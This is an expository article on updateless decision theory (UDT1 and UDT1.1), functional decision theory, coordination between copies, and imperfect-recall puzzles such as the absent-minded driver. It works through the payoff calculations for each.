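1. The agent holds a list of world-programs P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function over their execution histories, meaning everything that happens when the programs run.
2. It receives an input X.
3. For each possible output Y, it estimates how all the programs on the list would run if S returned Y on X. This gives a probability distribution P_Y over combinations of histories E1, E2, E3 and so on.
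4. It returns the output for which Σ P_Y(E1, E2, …) · U(E1, E2, …) is largest.

If the agent cares about what happens in each world independently of the others, its preferences reduce to a utility for each world's history and a weight for each world. The weights act as a prior that the agent never revises. The agent can still leave some programs out when it compares options. A program that never runs S on X, and does not otherwise depend on that output, adds the same amount to every option, so the agent can ignore it without setting its probability to zero.

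A "mathematical intuition" module carries out the third step. The agent has all the code but cannot work out everything that follows from it, so it needs the module to handle this logical uncertainty. Dai did not explain how the module would work. He called handling logical uncertainty an open problem, and said that maximizing expected utility was only a placeholder for the right method. A second open problem was how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. When Yudkowsky congratulated him in the comments, Dai replied that the proposal still had "huge gaps".

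### The mugging as a program

Dai wrote the mugging as a short program that takes the result of the coin toss. The agent's balance starts at $100. If the coin is heads, the program runs S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". If the coin is tails, the program runs Omega's prediction of what S would return on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". The two results have equal weight, and utility equals the final balance. With a perfect predictor, the balances are:

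| Output of S on "heads" | Balance if heads | Balance if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An agent that updates on "heads" compares only the figures in the heads column, $0 and $100, and refuses to pay. UDT1 pays because it compares the averages, which differ by the $4,950 that Nesov calculated.

The mathematical intuition module has to judge how good Omega is. Let r be the probability that Omega predicts payment if S returns "give $100", and let t be the probability that it predicts payment if S refuses:

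- Pay: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000r) = 50 + 5,000r
- Refuse: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000t) = 100 + 5,000t

Paying is better when r − t is greater than 0.01, meaning that it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point. A predictor that is right 51 per cent of the time about both kinds of agent is accurate enough, since paying is then worth 2,600 and refusing 2,550. With the sums in Yudkowsky's version, anything above a tenth of a percentage point would be enough. If the module found no link between the output and the prediction, UDT1 would keep the $100.

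A UDT1 agent does not believe that the coin might have landed tails after all, and it does not ignore what it was told. The word "heads" tells it which output it is choosing. It is now settling what S returns on "heads", and had it heard "tails" it would have been settling a different output. Where EDT's formula uses P(x | a, e), UDT1's is roughly:

EU(a) = Σ P(x | S returns a on input e) · U(x)

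The bar here stands for whatever the mathematical intuition module infers from the assumption, which need not be ordinary conditional probability. The observation e appears only in the description of the choice. TDT's formula also identifies the computation by its input, but it then uses the observation a second time by conditioning on "rest of universe", which UDT1 does not do.

Whether an agent updates on what it sees is a separate question from whether it should use causal, evidential or logical dependence. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box only if it expects the player to take just that box on seeing it full. A player who sees the million learns nothing more about the boxes from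 choosing, so EDT takes both, as CDT does. Functional decision theory, a later theory by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, takes one box. It uses a logical notion of causation, but the paper attributes its choice in this case to not conditioning on what the player has seen. The paper finds that a version of CDT with the same feature would also take one box, even with an ordinary physical notion of causation.

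### An urn and a red room

An agent that never updates can still learn, as Dai's second example shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and every order of drawing them has equal weight. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. It then scores the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appeared, so a confident and correct forecast scores close to zero and a confident mistake scores far below zero. The agent aims for the highest average score.

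Suppose the first ball is red. An agent that updates notes that four of the nine remaining balls are red and states 4/9. UDT1 reaches the same figure from the full list of worlds. Of all the possible orders, 2/9 begin with two red balls and 5/18 begin with a red ball and then a white one. If the agent answers q on the input "red", its second forecast contributes the following to the average score in those worlds:

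(2/9) · log q + (5/18) · log(1 − q)

This is largest when q = (2/9) ÷ (2/9 + 5/18) = 4/9. Worlds where the first ball is white keep their full weight, but S never receives the input "red" in them, so they contribute the same amount for every q.

In Dai's sample run, the balls came out red, red, white, white, red, red, red and then three whites. The agent's forecast probabilities of red were 5/10, 4/9, 3/8, 3/7, 3/6, 2/5 and 1/4, then zero for the last three balls, for a total score of −7.98. A Bayesian forecaster would have given the same numbers. The total is the base-2 logarithm of 1/252, because there are 252 equally likely colour sequences. Dai suggested that the agent could deduce the rule "red balls left divided by balls left", or approximate it by trying random functions from histories to forecasts and keeping the one with the best average score.

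Yudkowsky thought of a case with stranger results. If a coin lands tails, you wake up in a red room. If it lands heads, an enormous number of copies of you wake up in green rooms and one wakes up in a red room. If you wake up in a red room and think of yourself as a random pick from all the copies in your world, you will be almost certain the coin landed tails, since a red room was so unlikely after heads. But each of the two worlds contains exactly one run of S with the input "red room", and the worlds have equal weight. A UDT1 agent that cares only about its total winnings in each world will therefore accept a bet on tails only at even odds or better, as if tails had a probability of 50 per cent.

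Yudkowsky called this "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards", and said he did not yet know how to describe the algorithm's behaviour in terms of belief. But he thought there might be an argument that anyone who expected to face counterfactual muggings must adopt the theory. Six days after Dai's post, he wrote in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of TDT's open problems. Dai credited Nesov with the idea of solving the mugging without updating.

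### When updating does no harm

Under Dai's post, a commenter suggested that Bayesian updating might be only an approximation, valid when the agent's actions meet certain independence assumptions. The umbrella example met those assumptions, and a short derivation shows what they are in general. Let w stand for a possible world, P(w) for its prior probability, o(w) for the observation the agent receives in it, and s(o) for the action that strategy s assigns to observation o. In general, the payoff in a world can depend on the whole strategy:

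EU(s) = Σ P(w) · U(w, s), summed over all worlds

Now suppose that the payoff in each world depends only on the action the agent takes at the observation it receives there. Then U(w, s) is just U(w, s(o(w))), and the worlds can be grouped by observation:

EU(s) = Σ P(o) · [ Σ P(w | o) · U(w, s(o)) ]

The outer sum runs over observations, and the inner sum runs over the worlds in which the agent receives o. The bracket is what an updating agent calculates after seeing o. Multiplying it by P(o), a positive constant, doesn't change which action is best. Each action s(o) appears in only one bracket, so the agent can maximize each bracket separately and get the best overall strategy. The same holds for the forecaster with the urn.

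The mugging breaks the condition on payoffs. Its expected utility is:

0.5 · U(heads, s("heads")) + 0.5 · U(tails, s("heads"))

The second term describes a world in which the agent observes tails, but its value depends on what the agent would do after heads. An agent that updates on heads drops the second term and maximizes the first. UDT1 keeps every term that depends on the action it is choosing.

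The derivation also assumes that what the agent observes in a given world does not depend on its strategy. This assumption fails in Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes. The hitchhiker reaches the city only if he would pay once there, so P(o) depends on his strategy and he can no longer ignore it as a constant.

Both kinds of failure can occur without a being like Omega. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that it treats as equivalent to the mugging. Alice receives a high or low card at random and may show it. Bob, who reasons well about Alice, then states a probability p that her card is high, and she loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will infer that any hidden card is high, and she will lose a full dollar whenever she holds a high one. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob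 says 50 per cent every time and she loses 25 cents. Hiding a low card therefore costs her 25 cents, but the same policy would have saved her 75 cents if she had been dealt a high card.

Keeping every relevant term can also count against paying Omega. A commenter under Nesov's post invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega's request and asks for nothing. Suppose an agent's prior probability is p for meeting No-mega and 1 − p for meeting Omega. A strategy of paying Omega is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) and a strategy of refusing is worth 10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33 per cent. UDT1 gives the No-mega worlds the same weight after Omega appears as before, because No-mega's payment depends on the output UDT1 is now choosing. An agent that started out thinking the two beings equally likely would therefore refuse. One reader objected that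 No-mega hardly matters once Omega has appeared, but that is how an updating agent would reason. The claim that UDT1 pays in the mugging therefore assumes that its list gives little weight to worlds that punish payment.

In Dai's mugging program, each world's payoff depends on a single output of S, even if that output is for an observation the agent doesn't make in that world. UDT1 can therefore choose its outputs one at a time and still arrive at the best strategy. It may miss the best strategy when a single payoff depends on the outputs for two different observations, so Dai revised the theory to UDT1.1.

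## Why can the best action for each observation add up to a bad strategy?

UDT1, the algorithm Dai published in 2009, picks one output for the input it has received. In *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, posted on 19 February 2010, he admitted that when working through examples he had often described the agent as finding the best complete function from inputs to outputs, then returning that function's output for its input. He had assumed that both methods would give the same result, because UDT1 takes account of the logical correlations between its instances, until he found an apparent counterexample.

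### Two copies that must give different answers

Somebody copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Without communicating, each copy must answer A or B. If their answers differ, each gets $10, and if they match, neither gets anything. Both copies run the same program S, and both want the total winnings to be as large as possible. There are four strategies:

| Answer on "1" | Answer on "2" | Each copy gets | Total |
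|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 | 0 |
| A | B | $10 | 20 |
| B | A | $10 | 20 |
| B | B | $0 | 0 |

Anyone choosing a whole row of this table would take the second or the third. A UDT1 agent that receives "1" chooses only the first entry in a row. It compares what would happen if S returned A on "1" with what would happen if S returned B. The payoff also depends on what S returns on "2", so the agent has to estimate how the output on "2" varies with the output on "1".

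Suppose the agent expects the other copy to give the same answer, as in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Then A and B are both worth 0. If the agent breaks the tie by choosing the letter that comes first in the alphabet, both copies answer A and get nothing. Suppose instead that it expects the other copy to give the opposite answer. Then A and B are both worth 20, but the same rule makes both copies answer A, so the prediction of 20 is false. The copies would do better if each tossed a coin, since they would then differ half the time and earn 10 on average.

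The agent could also treat the other copy's answer as independent of its own. If it thinks the other copy will answer A with probability p, then answering A has an expected payoff of 20(1 − p) and answering B has one of 20p, so it answers A when p is below one half. But the second copy reasons the same way, so if it assigns the same p to the first copy answering A, it gives the same answer and they again earn nothing.

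To succeed, the program must treat "1" differently from "2", but the game gives it no reason to, because swapping the numbers doesn't change any payoff. Dai concluded that the copies could not coordinate by reasoning from logical correlation alone.

LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* has an example in which the second instance exists only in a simulation. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. Let q be the agent's probability that its counterpart picks $20. The expected payoff is 20q dollars for picking $20 and 10(1 − q) dollars for picking $10, so $10 looks better whenever q is below one third. An agent that starts with such a low q will pick $10 after heads and $10 after tails, so it will be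 right to expect its counterpart to pick $10. Each action is the best one for its observation, given the other action, but the agent receives $10 when it could have received $20 by picking $20 in both cases.

An agent that assumed its two instances were perfectly correlated would choose correctly in the coin game, because it would compare 20 with 10. In Dai's game, the same assumption makes both options look worthless. No single assumption about how an agent's instances are correlated works in both games.

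### UDT1.1

Dai's revised algorithm does not need to guess what the other instance will do, because it chooses for both:

1. On receiving an input X, put it aside.
2. For each possible strategy, estimate how all the world-programs would run if S implemented that strategy, and calculate the expected utility.
3. Select the strategy with the highest expected utility, using a fixed rule to break ties.
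4. Look up the selected strategy's entry for X and return it.

McAllister states the calculation in step 2 formally. With s for a strategy, it is:

EU(s) = Σ M(s, E) · U(E)

The sum runs over all combinations E of execution histories, with one history for each world-program, and U(E) is the utility of E. M is the mathematical intuition, and M(s, E) is the probability it assigns to E assuming that the agent's program implements s. The agent returns s*(X), where s* is the strategy with the highest total.

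In UDT1, the corresponding term is M(X, Y, E), the probability of E if the program returns Y on X. UDT1.1 has no X in its formula, so the calculation gives the same result whatever the agent has seen. McAllister notes that an agent that remembers s* never has to calculate another expected utility, because it can look up its answers in s*.

In the coin game, UDT1.1 compares $10 for always picking $10, $20 for always picking $20, and nothing for the two mixed strategies, so it takes the $20. In Dai's game, two strategies tie at 20, so the copies need a shared rule for choosing between them. If copy 1 chose "A on 1, B on 2" and copy 2 chose "B on 1, A on 2", both would answer A, even though each had chosen an optimal strategy. Separate coin tosses would cause this kind of failure half the time. If both copies instead choose whichever strategy comes first in a fixed order, such as the alphabetical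 order of the entries, they both choose "A on 1, B on 2".

The rule must also ignore the input. Both copies can follow the fixed rule "Among the best strategies, prefer one in which I answer A", but copy 1 would then choose the second row of the table and copy 2 the third. The copies are identical programs that run steps 2 and 3 before looking at their inputs, so any deterministic rule they apply at that stage will give both the same strategy.

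### Could UDT1 have managed?

In a LessWrong discussion, McAllister took up a suggestion of Nesov's and argued that UDT1 could already win Dai's game. Dai had left the mathematical intuition unspecified, so McAllister specified one. For each copy and each output the copy might consider, it predicts a single outcome with certainty:

| Copy | Output considered | Predicted answers (copy 1, copy 2) | Total |
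|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A, B | 20 |
| 1 | B | B, B | 0 |
| 2 | A | A, A | 0 |
| 2 | B | A, B | 20 |

Copy 1 answers A, copy 2 answers B, and they collect $20. McAllister also thought the predictions were sensible in themselves. If someone tampered with copy 1 and made it answer B, copy 2 would still answer B, as predicted in the second line.

Nesov called this cheating because, in his view, McAllister had picked the winning strategy himself and then written it into the agent's intuition. By the same method, Nesov argued, one could "prove" that some UDT1 agent makes the worst possible choice in any given problem. McAllister replied that he was offering an existence proof. Some UDT1 agents win the game, so winning does not require UDT1.1. Where a good intuition comes from was an open problem, which Dai had not claimed to solve either.

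He then tried to answer the charge by deriving the intuition from general conditions that didn't mention which outcome was good. The intuition's predictions had to be certain. The agent had to receive the utility it expected from its chosen output. And the prediction for each output the agent did not choose had to match what would happen if someone changed that output and left the rest of the program alone. McAllister found that only two intuitions met all three conditions. One leads to A and B and the other to B and A, both of which win.

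Nesov was not persuaded, because he regarded mathematical intuition as a general algorithm that has to work on any problem, so nobody gets to choose its results for a particular game. If two sets of predictions are equally defensible, the algorithm should be uncertain which is right. He allowed that it might slightly favor one, and that this might be enough to coordinate the copies.

McAllister did not expect his conditions to work in general, and the coin game shows that they don't. An intuition could predict with certainty, after either result, that the other instance will pick $10. The agent would then get the $10 it expects, and if someone forced one instance to pick $20, the choices would clash and pay nothing, as the intuition predicts. This intuition meets every condition but leaves the agent with half the money it could have earned. A second intuition, under which both instances pick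 $20, also meets them all. Someone building the agent could choose the second because it earns more, but they would then be comparing whole strategies, as UDT1.1 does. McAllister's existence proof is still valid, but it does not give UDT1 a way to find the right intuition, whereas UDT1.1 doesn't need one that already favours the winning answer.

Dai asked whether McAllister's approach could be extended to two agents who differ only in what they want. In his example, each chooses C or D. If they choose differently, the one who chose D gets 5 and the other gets 4, and if they choose alike, both get 0. UDT1.1 doesn't solve this game either. Nesov explained that UDT1.1's method works for copies because the agent as it was before the observations controls what both copies will do. It is much less clear how a copy that has seen one number could control a copy that has seen the other. Two agents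 with different goals have no common predecessor that could choose for both, and no single utility function by which to rank the strategies.

### Two differences between TDT and UDT1.1

TDT and UDT1.1 differ in whether the agent updates on its observation and in whether it chooses an action or a strategy. Writers often use "updateless" to cover both not updating and choosing a strategy, but an agent can do either without the other. The table is derived from the definitions and assumes logical dependence in every row. "Pays" and "refuses" describe what the agent does in counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed heads.

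| Updates on the observation? | Chooses | Theory | Counterfactual mugging | Two-copy game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | an action | TDT | refuses | depends on how it links the two outputs |
| No | an action | UDT1 | pays | depends on how it links the two outputs |
| Yes | a strategy | no standard name | refuses | wins |
| No | a strategy | UDT1.1 | pays | wins |

The third row describes the least familiar kind of agent, which conditions on what it has seen, ranks complete strategies by its new probabilities, and takes the action that the top-ranked strategy prescribes for what it has seen. In the mugging, it conditions on heads, which rules out the worlds where Omega might have paid it. Every strategy that hands over the money now scores $100 less than one that keeps it, so the agent refuses. Choosing a whole strategy does not help, because the agent scores its strategies only in worlds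 where the coin landed heads.

In the two-copy game, the same agent learns that it is number 1. The other copy still exists in the same world and affects the payoff, so the four strategies keep their scores. Both copies break the tie in the same way, so they choose the same strategy and win. Because learning its number doesn't change the scores, updating doesn't hurt this agent, and refusing to update doesn't help UDT1. Unlike the mugging, where the result depends on whether an agent updates, Dai's game depends on whether it chooses a whole strategy or one action at a time.

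The two features can still interact. Suppose each copy gets an extra dollar if they answer A and B, in that order, when it rains, or B and A when it is dry. Rain and dry weather are equally likely, and each copy sees a separate forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time. An updating copy that sees "rain" expects $10.80 from "A on 1, B on 2" and $10.20 from the reverse, so it chooses the first strategy. One that sees "dry" chooses the reverse. When the forecasts disagree, which happens 32 per cent of the time, the copies follow different strategies, give the same answer, and get nothing. They average $7.44 each. UDT1.1 agents rank the strategies before looking at either forecast, find it best to ignore the weather, and average $10.50. An agent that updates can therefore coordinate by choosing strategies only if its instances' observations don't lead them to rank the strategies differently.

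*The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post, uses a larger grid with three axes. The first is what an agent supposes when it considers an option. The second is how choices made before receiving information should relate to choices made afterwards. The third is how to score a gamble. The post describes these axes as "provably entangled", meaning that a position on one can restrict the positions available on another.

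### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) defines functional decision theory (FDT) by a relation called *subjunctive dependence*, which holds between two things when both depend on the output of the same function. Two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, are related in this way when they multiply the same numbers. Causal dependence is a special case. A scribe in Paris who writes down what her calculator shows depends on it both causally and subjunctively. A coincidental match is not subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would leave the one in Tokyo pink.

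The paper's formula for FDT is:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E[ V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) ]

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is the observation and V is utility. E stands for the expected value, and "do" for setting a node in the graph, as in TDT. Inside the brackets, FDT(P, G, x) is the name of a node that represents the output of the agent's own calculation. The agent can use this node without knowing its value, by the kind of self-reference that TDT also relies on. The paper's formula for CDT, by comparison, is:

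CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E[ V | do( Act = a ), Obs = x ]

A CDT agent conditions on its observation and sets the node for its physical act. An FDT agent instead sets the node for its decision function's output. As in UDT1, it uses the observation only to determine which node to set and does not condition on it.

This removes a difficulty that TDT had with Parfit's hitchhiker, where the traveller accepts his rescue as a fact and then overrides it. In the paper's version, the driver wants $1,000, she detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy, and being left in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000. If she is equally accurate about travellers who would pay and travellers who would refuse, the expected value of paying is 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990, and that of refusing is 0.99 × (−1,000,000) = −990,000. An FDT agent in the city has never conditioned on its rescue,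 so it compares these two figures and pays without having to override anything.

The formula maximizes over actions, so FDT as the paper states it belongs in the second row of the table, with UDT1. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that maximizes over strategies, and that the difference matters in certain dilemmas with several agents but not in any the paper discusses. That version belongs in the fourth row, with UDT1.1.

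Dai's game is one of the dilemmas where it matters whether FDT chooses a single output or a whole strategy. An FDT agent that follows the published formula has one node for its output on "1" and another for its output on "2". Whether setting the first also changes the second depends on the graph, which the theory takes as given. A strategy version can add a node upstream of both outputs and set it to a complete rule, such as "A on 1, B on 2". A claim that FDT wins or loses a coordination game is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the version.

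An agent that chooses a whole strategy must still imagine its own program returning something it does not in fact return. *Functional Decision Theory* considers a variant in which the agent asks, "What if I made my decisions using a different function?" The agent goes through a list of functions and imitates the one that would have served it best. But in Newcomb's problem, the predictor has examined the function the agent really uses. To get the right answer, the agent must imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved like the listed function it is considering, which is the same impossible supposition. An agent using UDT1.1 must also make this supposition when it considers what would happen if S implemented a strategy that S will not in fact implement.

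### Surgery or conditioning

The strategy version of FDT and UDT1.1 still differ in how they treat dependence. *Updateless Decision Theory* describes TDT as more like CDT and UDT as more like EDT. It quotes Soares as saying that Dai does not endorse FDT's focus on reasoning with causal-style graphs, and hopes for an account that comes out of "evidential-style conditioning on a logically uncertain distribution". Soares recalled that this was one reason Dai declined to be listed as a co-author of the FDT paper.

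In Dai's approach, the agent treats "this source code outputs this strategy" as a logical statement whose truth it does not yet know. It conditions on that statement, as it would on any other information, to get the probabilities of the outcomes. It needs no separate graph because its probabilities already include any links between its output and the rest of the world. Yudkowsky and Soares keep TDT's surgery on the graph, which removes the links from upstream nodes to the agent's output.

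Conditioning on an action can give a different answer from asking what would happen if the agent took it. In the FDT paper's example, an agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. Conditional on her taking the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had simply taken the $1 instead, she would be $99 poorer. Yudkowsky and Soares think only the second line of reasoning should guide her. Anyone who prefers conditioning needs some way to exclude the first, which resembles a mistake Drescher described, in which an agent infers that an inferior action must be good because it would only have chosen a good one.

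Surgery avoids that mistake but requires a correct graph, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how an agent could obtain one. They say that learning the structure of subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. In a footnote, they leave open the possibility of an evidential version of FDT close to what Dai wants. They did not adopt it because nobody had a formal definition of conditional probability that works when the condition is logically false, such as a program returning B when it actually returns A.

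## Can separate local choices recover the best strategy?

An agent that compares whole strategies, as UDT1.1 does, has kⁿ strategies to compare, where k is the number of actions and n is the number of possible observations. Three actions and ten observations give 59,049 strategies, and thirty observations give about 206 trillion. Memory increases the number further, because every sequence of past signals counts as a separate observation. An agent that receives one of two signals each day and remembers them all could have any of 1,024 records on the tenth day. With two actions, it could respond to those records in 2¹⁰²⁴ ways, a number with 309 digits, while an agent making a local choice would compare only the two actions.

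An agent that remembers everything and faces no copies or predictors can do as well by choosing one action at a time as by choosing a whole strategy. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a "no single improvement" property, under which a strategy is optimal if the agent cannot do better at any point by changing only its action there. The agent can therefore find the best strategy by starting from its last decision and working backwards.

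The property can fail under *imperfect recall*, when an agent lacks information it had earlier. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) points out that the same model covers both forgetting and a program that runs in several places at once, or first in a simulation and later in the real world. Each run acts without knowing what the others saw. Results about forgetful agents therefore apply to many of the copies and simulations in the literature on TDT and UDT.

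### Best strategies and equilibria

Choosing a strategy can be modeled as a game with a separate player for each observation, who picks the action for that observation and receives the agent's utility. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The best strategy is always an equilibrium, because changing one of its actions gives another strategy, and no strategy scores higher. But an equilibrium may not be the best strategy, because reaching a better one may require changing two or more actions at once.

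Suppose Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two buttons. If both press button 1, each wins $100. If both press button 2, each wins $200. If they press different buttons, they win nothing. Both pressing 2 is an equilibrium, and so is both pressing 1, because a player who switched alone would win nothing. In a third equilibrium, each presses button 2 with probability 1/3. Each button then has an expected value of $66.67, so neither player can gain by changing, although both earn less on average than in either of the other equilibria.

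If Alice and Bob are copies running UDT1, they can still get the $200. One way to make UDT1 precise is to replace its mathematical intuition with a search for proofs. The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if every instance that receives this observation takes action a, the utility is u", and takes the action with the highest proven utility. Alice and Bob receive the same observation, so each can prove that pressing 2 yields $200 and pressing 1 yields $100.

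The same agent has trouble with a game that has only one equilibrium. An experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. If both players obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100, and if neither does, they get nothing. Obeying is better whatever the other player does, so a player who took the other's choice as given would obey. But a proof-searching UDT1 agent told to press 1 cannot prove that pressing 1 yields any particular sum. This is because it doesn't know what the other player was told, and its output for "press 1" doesn't determine its output for "press 2".

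UDT1.1 compares complete rules. If each instruction is an independent fair coin toss, "obey" is worth $500, "always press 1" is worth $175 and "disobey" is worth nothing. A UDT1 agent that used probabilities instead of proofs would probably obey too, unless it thought its obedience made the other player less likely to obey. Local choice can therefore settle on an inferior equilibrium or, depending on how the agent reasons about its other instances, fail to find any equilibrium.

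Economists encountered the first of these difficulties in *team theory*, the study of groups whose members share a goal but have different information. Roy Radner distinguished a team optimum, which no joint change can improve, from decision rules that are optimal person by person, which no member can improve alone. He showed that the two coincide when the payoff is a smooth, concave function of the members' decisions. Concavity means that a compromise between two joint decisions is worth at least the average of the two. The button game is not concave, because the compromise between "both press 1" and "both press 2" has each player press each button with probability 1/2, which is worth $75, less than the average of $150.

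Piccione and Rubinstein trace a related view of imperfect recall to J. R. Isbell, who in 1957 described the decision maker as an organization of many agents with the same interests. The agents receive instructions in advance, and these instructions together form the strategy. In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, someone chooses twice but forgets the first choice before making the second. The person can be stuck with an inferior pair of choices because each is the best response to the other, and improving the outcome would require changing both when only one can be changed at a time.

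### The absent-minded driver

Some agents cannot tell one decision from the next. In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look identical, and at either one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. LessWrong's page *absent minded driver dilemma* notes that his two decisions are correlated because his memory is poor, without any Omega to predict them.

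Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. To get home he must do different things at two places he cannot distinguish, so it helps to randomize. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he reaches home with probability p(1 − p) and the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is:

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now suppose he reaches an exit, having planned to continue with probability 2/3. Over many trips he would see the first exit every time and the second on two trips out of three, so three of every five exits he sees are first exits. It therefore seems reasonable to believe with probability 3/5 that he is at the first. If he keeps that belief fixed and picks a new p for the rest of the journey, he expects:

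(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

The best p is now 1/3, which appears to be worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. He therefore wants to change his mind, although his preferences are the same and he always knew he would reach an exit. If he followed the new rule from the start, he would average only 1.

He does not stay with the new rule either. If he continues with probability 1/3, three out of four of his visits are to the first exit, and with that belief the best p is 1/2. Repeating the calculation leads to p = 4/9, the only value that recalculating leaves unchanged. Its expected payoff is about 1.19, less than the 4/3 he could have had by not recalculating.

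The conflict disappears if he reviews only his present action and takes the other exit as settled. Suppose he believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first exit, and expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other one:

- Exit: (3/5) × 0 + (2/5) × 4 = 8/5
- Continue: (3/5) × [(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 4] + (2/5) × 1 = 8/5

The two actions are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every optimal strategy passes this test, which they call modified multiself consistency.

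Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that this is the right test and that there is "no paradox or inconsistency". At either exit, the driver knows that the same reasoning applies at the other, but he can determine only what he does where he is. He can coordinate the two choices only before he sets out.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, reply that this assumption is plausible but not compulsory. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would convince a driver that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do when identical circumstances recur. They also question Itzhak Gilboa's proposal to treat the driver as two independent agents, each equally likely to reach the first exit. In that game, one agent could always exit while the other always continued, for an average payoff of 2. No forgetful driver can achieve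 this, because he cannot know which agent he is.

Another puzzle is that, even if he keeps to the plan, he values the trip at 4/3 in the bar but at 8/5 at an exit. He would therefore refuse an offer of 4/3 to stop once he reached an exit. His valuation is higher there because trips that pass the first exit turn out better on average and include two visits instead of one, so they get more weight.

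*The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion note by Aumann, Hart and Perry, shows why this need not be a mistake. A passenger is in a car that may leave the highway at either of two exits. The car continues past each exit it reaches with probability 1/2, and he forgets each one after passing it. At each exit he can pay $30 for a ticket that wins $100 if the car passes both. Buying a single ticket at the start loses $5 on average, because it wins only a quarter of the time. Buying one at every exit he reaches gains $5 on average, because a ticket bought at the second exit wins half the time. He is right to be more optimistic at an exit than at the start, because he may be at the second exit.

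Both instances of a UDT1 agent receive the same input, "exit", so the agent chooses one output for both. It continues with probability p = 2/3, which maximizes the expected payoff 4p − 3p², and it does not need to judge which exit it has reached.

### Matching beliefs to a decision theory

The driver's review depends on what he believes about where he is and what he assumes would also change if he acted differently. Tewolde and colleagues define two options for each. For the belief, *generalized thirding* gives each place a probability equal to its share of the visits the agent expects to make, which is how the driver arrived at 3/5. Under *generalized double halving*, the agent assigns probabilities to whole journeys, ruling out those that never produce the present observation and keeping the relative probabilities of the rest. Every journey passes an exit, so the driver leaves his probabilities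 for the three destinations unchanged.

(The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone is woken once if a coin lands heads and twice, without remembering the first time, if it lands tails. On waking, thirders give heads a probability of 1/3 and halvers give it 1/2.)

A CDT agent assumes that if it acted differently here, its other acts would stay as planned. An EDT agent assumes that it would act the same way wherever it has the same observation, because its act now is evidence about the others. The table gives the stable choices for each pairing. The figures are calculated from the driver's payoffs, with a causal halver dividing each trip's probability equally between the exits that trip passes.

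| Belief | Decision theory | Probability of continuing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | CDT | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Double halving | EDT | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Double halving | CDT | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Thirding | EDT | 0.53 | 1.28 |

EDT fits with halving because the evidential halver recalculates the advance payoff, 4p − 3p². CDT fits with thirding because the causal thirder's gain from continuing is proportional to the rate at which that payoff changes. If the driver makes continuing slightly more likely at both exits, his advance payoff changes at a rate of 4 − 6p. At an exit, the causal thirder calculates that continuing is better than exiting by (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). A trip contains 1 + p exit visits on average, and multiplying the gain per visit by this number gives 4 − 6p, so both calculations reach zero at the same p. Combining EDT with thirding distorts the driver's choice because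 good trips that pass two exits count twice in his beliefs, and he then also changes his action at both exits.

Tewolde and colleagues credit Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer with the general result. Every strategy that is best in advance is an equilibrium for EDT with double halving, and every equilibrium of that kind is also one for CDT with thirding. Neither step works in reverse. In an example from the 2023 paper, an agent chooses L, C or R without knowing whether it has already chosen L once, and later chooses X or Y. Going L, R, X pays 5, going R, Y pays 1, and every other route pays nothing:

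- Always choosing C, with X planned for later, pays nothing. A causal thirder is content with it, because no single change of action leads to a prize.
- An evidential halver would leave that strategy, because tossing a coin between L and R at every such choice pays 5/4 on average. But it would be content with R and then Y, which pays 1, since switching only the later choice to X would lose the prize.
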